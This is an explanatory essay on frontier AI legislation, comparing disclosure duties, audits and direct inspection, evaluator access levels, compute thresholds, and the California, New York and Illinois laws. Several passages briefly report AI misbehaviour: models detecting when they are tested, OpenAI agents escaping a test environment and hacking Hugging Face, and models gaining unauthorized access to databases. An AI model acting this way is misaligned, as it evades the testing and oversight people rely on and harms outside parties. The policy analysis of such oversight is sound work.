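# Disclosure, Baseline Standards and Direct Inspection in AI Legislation

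## What a law can require, and who may look inside

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write, program and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them at great expense and keep most details of how they work secret. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have been writing rules for these companies. The American bills target rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

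AI rules are more alike than the disputes over them suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and finds four measures in all of them. A developer writes a safety framework, which is its plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks; publishes it, often with redactions; assesses its models for dangerous abilities; and acts against the dangers it finds. The paper finds no clear agreement on whether an outsider must check any of this.

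Debates about AI legislation tend to conflate what a developer must do with who checks whether it has done it. These are separate questions, because a law can impose a strict duty with only weak checks, or provide for thorough checks without imposing any duty.

### Duties and checkers

The lightest requirement a law can impose is a disclosure duty, which makes developers publish information or report it to a government but doesn't set how safe a model must be. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, works mainly this way. Large developers must publish a safety framework and state whether they used an outside auditor, but they don't have to hire one.

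A baseline standard is a minimum level of safety or practice, set or approved by government, that every covered developer must meet. The European Union's AI Act sets such standards for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and medical diagnosis. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the maker of such a system must have risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs in place.

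Companies can also promise good conduct without any law. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation.

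The public can read and judge whatever a developer publishes, and an auditor whom the developer picks and pays may see more. A government can also license private bodies to do the checking (called independent verification organizations in several bills) or send its own examiners. The European rules for high-risk systems use licensed bodies in some cases, notably for biometric systems such as facial recognition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, put transparency and independent verification in the same subtitle. A month later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the prospect of a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers.

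An executive order of June 2026 shows that who may inspect an AI system is largely separate from what the law requires of its developer. Newsday reported that federal officials may vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but that developers' participation is voluntary.

Checkers also differ in the question they answer. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and the test consists of ten easy questions. In a compliance audit, the auditor asks whether the developer did what its framework says, so the company passes if staff asked the ten questions, whereas in an adequacy assessment, the assessor asks whether ten easy questions are good enough. Illinois lawmakers made outside evaluation mandatory in SB 315. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition,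 which campaigns for such laws, compares the new auditors to accounting firms that verify safety protocols and legal compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader role, in which auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice.

In direct inspection, a government, or someone acting under its authority, examines systems, records or model internals that the company does not show to the public. Verma and colleagues cite China as an example, where generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 provide for security assessments and inspections under government authority.

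| Arrangement | What the developer owes | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publication, or reports to a government | The public and officials, by reading | California's SB 53 |
| Voluntary best practice | Nothing enforceable | Whomever the company invites | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Baseline standard | A minimum level of safety or practice | The developer itself, a licensed body or a regulator | EU rules for high-risk AI systems |
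| Compliance audit | Conduct that matches its own safety framework | An outside auditor | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Adequacy assessment | A framework and safeguards that are good enough | An outside assessor free to disagree with the company | The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose |
| Direct inspection | Entry to non-public systems and records | A government or its delegate | China's rules on generative AI |

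Most real laws combine several rows, and they often treat the third column with less care than the second. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord does not define who counts as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's safeguards could later assess them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of scope. The gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them.

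### What sits behind the answers

How much a checker can find out depends on what the developer gives access to. A model's weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that scale the signals passing through its neural network and so determine how it turns an input into an answer. A thief who copies the weights has, for most purposes, stolen the model. Activations are the signals themselves, the intermediate values the network computes while working on a particular input. A developer can also share the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, logs of what the model has done, and the results of its own tests. Logs and test results reveal little about how to build a rival model, but they may be the quickest way to catch a false claim about safety.

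*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. This is enough to discover many dangerous abilities, particularly if the developer provides a version that does not refuse requests. It gives much weaker evidence that an ability is absent, because a model may have the ability and not show it in the test.

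Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's interior, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the weights and activations, compute gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would alter the output) and fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what abilities emerge. Researchers have begun to measure how much each increase in access helps an auditor.

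Charnock and colleagues rightly treat information and time separately. An evaluator with the model's weights for four days may well learn less than one with the developer's test records for a month. Short evaluations are common. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest assessments in Charnock and colleagues' scheme last more than 20 business days.

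### Which developers a law covers

Legislators also have to say whom a duty binds, and their usual yardstick is training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. It is a total and not a speed. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes roughly

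6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That puts it just over the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and places heavier duties on its developer. The usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. It comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, but state legislators have kept using it.

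Compute thresholds are popular mainly because they give regulators a simple, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A developer can calculate training compute before anyone has tested the model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

One problem is that a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶, with median forecasts of 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 or so. All these counts are uncertain, because outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute. Using the same source, the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted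 only about 18 models above 10²⁵ in May 2026, fewer than the earlier paper had counted a year before. The three it listed above 10²⁶ all date from 2025.

A deeper objection is that a model's ability no longer comes from training alone. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts training compute as a first filter but argues that it misses what a model gains later, when it spends longer on each question or works inside software that gives it tools and memory. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used ten thousand times as much computing to produce its answers. The paper adds that models of the time could not make good use of that much extra computing, but that laboratories were quickly getting better at making them do so.

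Many legislators add a test of company size. SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act combine the 10²⁶ threshold with annual revenue of $500 million. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, instead tests whether a developer spends more than $5 million on compute for the model in question and more than $100 million on compute for all its models over twelve months. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes regulating companies rather than models. It argues that existing thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier, and that models which keep learning may soon have no fixed version to regulate.

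Thresholds based on money exempt start-ups, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that rules for only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". European officials can partly address this problem by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

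The harm a crude threshold can do depends on what it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates substantive rules, such as a ban on certain deployments, from process rules, such as registration with the government. A mistaken ban is a large loss for the developer, whereas an unnecessary registration only means some paperwork. The paper defends compute and cost as perhaps the only workable proxies for risk until governments can evaluate it themselves.

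### Innovation and guardrails

The strongest argument against demanding rules is that nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees real benefits in outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as notoriously hard to construct. If legislators write today's tests into a statute, companies may have to keep running them long after researchers have found better ones. Worse, every company that passes a flawed test still gets a certificate. The group's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

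Another worry is the cost of outside evaluations, which require staff to set up secure access, negotiate terms and answer questions. A developer with forty employees may not have the staff that a rival with billions in revenue has, so a rule that legislators meant for the leading companies can end up shielding them from competition. Even Desai, whose firm would do the evaluations, warns that smaller developers could be priced out.

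Direct inspection can also expose developers' secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use a model's word probabilities to reconstruct details of its size and design, and that evaluators allowed to fine-tune it may learn how to get around its safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Trade secret law may also limit what a state can require developers to disclose.

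Advocates of outside checks reply that publication is not enough. As Brundage and colleagues point out, much of the detail that matters is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so the public document lacks what a reader would need to judge it. An honest company may be wrong about its own model because it tested for the wrong thing or in the wrong way, and a dishonest one can make its results look better than they are. Readers of a company's summary rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that, as of September 2026, safety claims still rested entirely on tests that companies ran themselves or on assessors they had selected.

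These advocates also dispute the idea that guardrails and innovation conflict. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help investors, insurers and customers commit to a technology they cannot inspect for themselves. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the example of the early internet to argue that early choices about a technology and its governance can set a course that is hard to leave. If that is right, a legislature that delays and lets companies set their own practices is also making an early choice that may be hard to reverse.

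Developers acknowledge that outside assessors can be useful. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes third-party assessors as a source of new methods, specialist expertise and extra capacity, in a mix that depends on the circumstances. The disagreement is mostly about who chooses the assessor, sets the scope and sees the results.

Some of the objections apply only to certain rules or kinds of access. The worry that a law would lock in bad methods is a strong argument against a statute with fixed tests, but a weak one against a duty to give a competent examiner access. The worry about leaks applies only to deep access, and other industries manage that risk with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts. Developers could also let evaluators run some white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on their own machines.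 Charnock and colleagues think safeguards like these would probably be enough, though some of the newer privacy-preserving tools are still too inefficient for very large computations.

But inspectors can't yet be counted on to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the audited company only at the highest. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

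## California's choice of published safety plans over mandatory audits, 2024–2025

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice later recommended combining publication with outside checks. Wiener also wrote SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans. The bill included an audit requirement for about six weeks in the summer of 2025, but the legislature passed it without that requirement a year after passing SB 1047, and Newsom signed it.

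### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A harm didn't count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

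Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol (SB 1047's term for a safety framework) specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the model's training and every running copy under its control. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not go ahead.

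That prohibition was a flexible baseline standard. The bill required reasonable care rather than listing tests to pass, and a court deciding whether a developer had taken such care could consider how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Better practice at one company would therefore have raised expectations of the others, but developers could not have known in advance exactly how much care was enough.

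The bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would see unredacted documents, examine the company's internal controls and list any violations. The developer would publish a redacted version of the report, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. Because the audit covered all these duties, including reasonable care, it would have been partly an adequacy assessment. Under the June 2024 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed, audits would have begun only in 2028, but a developer would then have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model.

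Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of the controls around the model counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed.

A developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with a $1 billion computing bill, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. A late audit that endangered nobody would not have triggered this penalty, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to comply.

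### The veto

The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because few models cost $100 million to train and the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. It also cited an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. By the end of the campaign, the bill's supporters included Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors.

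The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, which warned that liability would stifle small companies. Some opponents also said that developers could go to jail for what other people did with their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. Eight of California's representatives in Congress intervened, which Pho (2026) describes as unusual for a state bill in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

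Critics of the shutdown duty thought it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final text partly addressed these objections by exempting copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. But developers still had to assess what others might do by modifying their models, which is harder for a company that releases its weights publicly.

Newsom's veto message objected mainly to how the bill decided what to regulate. He warned of a false sense of security and complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Yet he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that consequences for bad actors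 must be "clear and enforceable". He did not single out the audits. Transformer attributes the veto to industry pressure, which may well have mattered, but the objection about small models was real.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, did little to answer that objection. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who objected to the bill, quoted Newsom's veto message to the legislature and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that smaller developers can build powerful models.

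### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, neither endorsed nor opposed any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, start from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase they take from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless measures, while one that waits may act too late to contain the danger. They propose policies that produce evidence. Developers would publish more about their risks and safeguards and report serious incidents, the law would protect employees who spoke up, and outside researchers would test the companies' claims. They call this approach "trust but verify".

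The historical cases are meant to justify each half of that phrase. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. They also suppressed independent research, which limited consumers' choices, weakened states' efforts to protect the public and led to expensive litigation. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments could have acted sooner if the law had forced the companies to publish their internal findings. The energy industry predicted harms from climate change in its internal studies, and they conclude from this history that independent experts should examine such work as well. They also cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

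Cases like these can only suggest what might happen with AI. In tobacco and oil, the hidden danger turned out to be real, so these cases are little help in judging how often such fears prove unfounded. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy states that it is not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency.

The case for outside checks is stronger for AI than in the two histories, because a tobacco company had the damning evidence in its files, whereas an AI developer may not have found the danger at all. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the value of disclosure "is naturally limited by the information these developers have". They say outside testers can add to that information because there are potentially thousands of them, their backgrounds are more varied than those of a company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.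 The report also cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could lead a developer to publish an honest but overly reassuring result.

The report's conclusion on this point was close to SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Transformer noted that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the bill, with the conspicuous exception of legal liability. During public comment on the draft, however, several respondents had warned that outside evaluation was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

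### How SB 53 gained and lost its audits

SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments based on the report, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amendments required large developers to publish safety protocols and reports on new models, but did not require audits.

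A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) persuaded Wiener to add mandatory audits. Its analysis compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The committee accepted that too few qualified auditors existed, so it set the start date at 2030 to give a market time to develop. Legislators had heard the same concern about other bills, such as AB 1405. The committee thought government should help create such a market when ordinary demand would not.

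The amendment would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show it everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of AI models. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The attorney general would have received only a high-level summary. This was purely a compliance audit, more limited than the one in SB 1047.

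Legislators removed the clause in late August 2025, Transformer reported. They also raised the revenue threshold, which a committee had added in July to protect smaller companies, from $100 million to $500 million.

Nobody has publicly taken credit for removing the audits. Transformer reports that industry lobbyists worked mostly in Wiener's office, where they complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The evidence that lobbying removed the audit clause is circumstantial, though the clause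 would be a natural target. Lehane's request concerned the state's requirements as a whole, and the trade groups' letters in the July analysis addressed a draft that had no audit clause yet.

Those letters do show what the industry disliked about disclosure itself. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill demanded detailed plans for speculative misuse and that even explaining a redaction could expose business secrets. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition said that publishing the required cybersecurity details would be like a bank posting its camera locations and guards' routines online. It also feared that developers would have to keep using a safety technique because they had named it in their published protocol, even after finding a better one.

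Anthropic supported the bill. By September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators had also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Companies now send summaries of these assessments confidentially to the California Office of Emergency Services.

### What the signed law requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs its internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as the possibility of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage. The developer may redact trade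 secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity or national security. It must review the framework every year and, as the National Law Review explains, publish any material change within 30 days.

Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The July draft would also have required developers to disclose how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the evaluators were independent, and whether the company had limited what they could tell the public or government officials. Those details would have helped readers judge how much to trust a favorable evaluation.

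Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes injury, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. The public can also report incidents.

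The law also forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks or violations, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection here too (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The July text protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, the signed law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue over retaliation, and the court can award their legal fees. An engineer on a product team who noticed a false safety claim might fall outside the definition, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

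Only the attorney general can bring a case over the other duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. Several violations could add up to more, but a large developer has more to fear from bad publicity and later lawsuits than from the fine.

| | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 amendments | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
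|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides 10²⁶ operations | Training compute above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | The developer's own protocol | The developer's own framework |
| Shutdown | Must be possible | Must disclose whether it is possible | No duty to make it possible |
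| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The best argument for SB 53 is that it will help legislators write better rules later. Developers know more than anyone about their models, and nobody yet knows which safety practices work. If the law makes each company describe its methods and results, outsiders can compare them, and legislators can eventually require the methods that prove effective. A coalition of the bill's supporters told the Assembly committee that this requirement would place little burden on large developers, since they were already doing most of what it asked voluntarily.

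In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues drew heavily on documents that companies had published about their own models to show that the dangers had grown since the veto. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well enough in cyberattack tests to trigger an early warning. Without these voluntary disclosures, the case for any law would have been weaker.

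But voluntary disclosure was patchy. The report found "systemic opacity in key areas", and the committee noted that the documents companies publish with new models varied so much in depth that some models could look safer than they were. SB 53's clearest contribution is to make publication compulsory and false statements punishable. A published framework could also help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care if someone later sues a developer.

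The most common objection is that the law is hard to enforce, because a reader of a safety framework cannot see whether staff followed it. Transformer concluded that, without audits, catching a violation "would depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes much the same argument, and expects the attorney general to have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. The narrowing of whistleblower protection therefore weakens enforcement more than it would in a law that required audits.

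Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, a problem that the kind of audits proposed in July 2025 would not have fixed. A company could publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also abandon an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. A developer that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it unless its own framework said so. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a model for federal law, and it quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

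Holding companies only to their own promises encourages them to make vague ones. The more precisely a developer describes its tests, the easier it is to prove that it skipped one, so a cautious lawyer will advise vaguer language. The July audit clause would have discouraged this, because auditors would have reported passages too unclear to check. Without that clause, the law may yield less useful evidence than its supporters hope, even from companies that obey it.

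### The first year

SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026. The first prominent test of its incident rules came that year, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Pho reported in September, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Wiener responded that Newsom should have accepted his original bill.

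He has a point about the definitions. SB 1047 would have covered a critical failure of a developer's controls even if no one was harmed, provided the failure demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Whether the Hugging Face hack met that condition is arguable, but the test would at least have been about risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires injury or catastrophe. That is an awkward threshold for a law meant to gather evidence, because near misses are far more common than disasters and can yield much the same lessons.

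The most detailed defense of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues write that several risks went from hypothetical to documented within a year, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They argue that how much the law achieves will depend on decisions California is still making, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

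They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Critics had identified largely the same gaps before the law took effect. The concession carries some weight because it comes from people close to the law, who might have been expected to defend it as sufficient. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and one of the contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led it. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

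Ziosi and colleagues say that the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims. SB 53 gives officials incident reports, confidential summaries and the power to sue, but it does not provide for anyone to visit a developer and examine the underlying tests. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is responsible for enforcing SB 53, has joined a state senator in proposing a bill that would strengthen the rules and slow AI development.

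## Illinois, New York and California in 2026: outside auditors and the promises they check

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. New York legislators had dropped a similar requirement from their bill a year earlier. In September 2026, California set up rules for AI auditors but did not require frontier developers to hire one. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, says California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated.

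### New York's RAISE Act

The original March 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had four main requirements for developers: write a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents and refrain from firing employees who flagged risks. According to *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the third party would have verified compliance, and the attorney general would have received an annual report.

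Legislators removed the audits and the employee protections before they passed the bill in June 2025. MultiState mentions concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said that New York labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to heavy industry influence. It also states incorrectly that New York had passed the audit requirement before removing it. The bill the legislature passed had no audit clause.

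That bill still went well beyond disclosure. Its text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes that a model committed with little human involvement. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The attorney general could read the safety plan with almost no redactions and seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under the bill, New York would have had a baseline standard but no outside auditor to check whether developers met it.

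Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. New York governors can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it afterwards, and MultiState estimates that Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, calls the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports identical. The amended law drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and applies its main duties only to developers above California's revenue threshold.

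These duties take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they cover developers who make their models available in New York but not companies that only build products on someone else's model. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

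New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the office's powers include issuing rules, charging developers fees and publishing an annual report on AI safety. Having staff to read what developers submit may matter as much as the shorter deadline, but the staff will mostly be reading developers' accounts of themselves. As in California, a large developer can truthfully report that no outside evaluator took part in its risk assessments. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the law leaves the use of outside evaluators almost entirely up to the developer.

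### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois legislators took up audits again in May 2026 and passed an audit bill 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the trade groups NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

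The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York and California. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the compute total, and affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million revenue threshold. The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", those above both thresholds.

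The Act takes effect in two steps. From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. Frontier developers must also start reporting critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in most cases and 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire one. The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so the first auditors will have little conduct to examine. The Act sets no deadline for their first report.

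The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, it can require them to read documents on its premises without copying anything or taking notes. The Act does not specify whether an auditor may run the model. An auditor who doubts a reported test score might think it necessary to repeat the test, and the developer might disagree.

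The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency. In it, the auditor must explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor must also describe the methods used, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

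Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request an unredacted copy.

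This is a serious weakness. A developer that blacked out evidence of a violation without a valid reason would be breaking the law, but officials could judge the redaction only by the developer's own description of it. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

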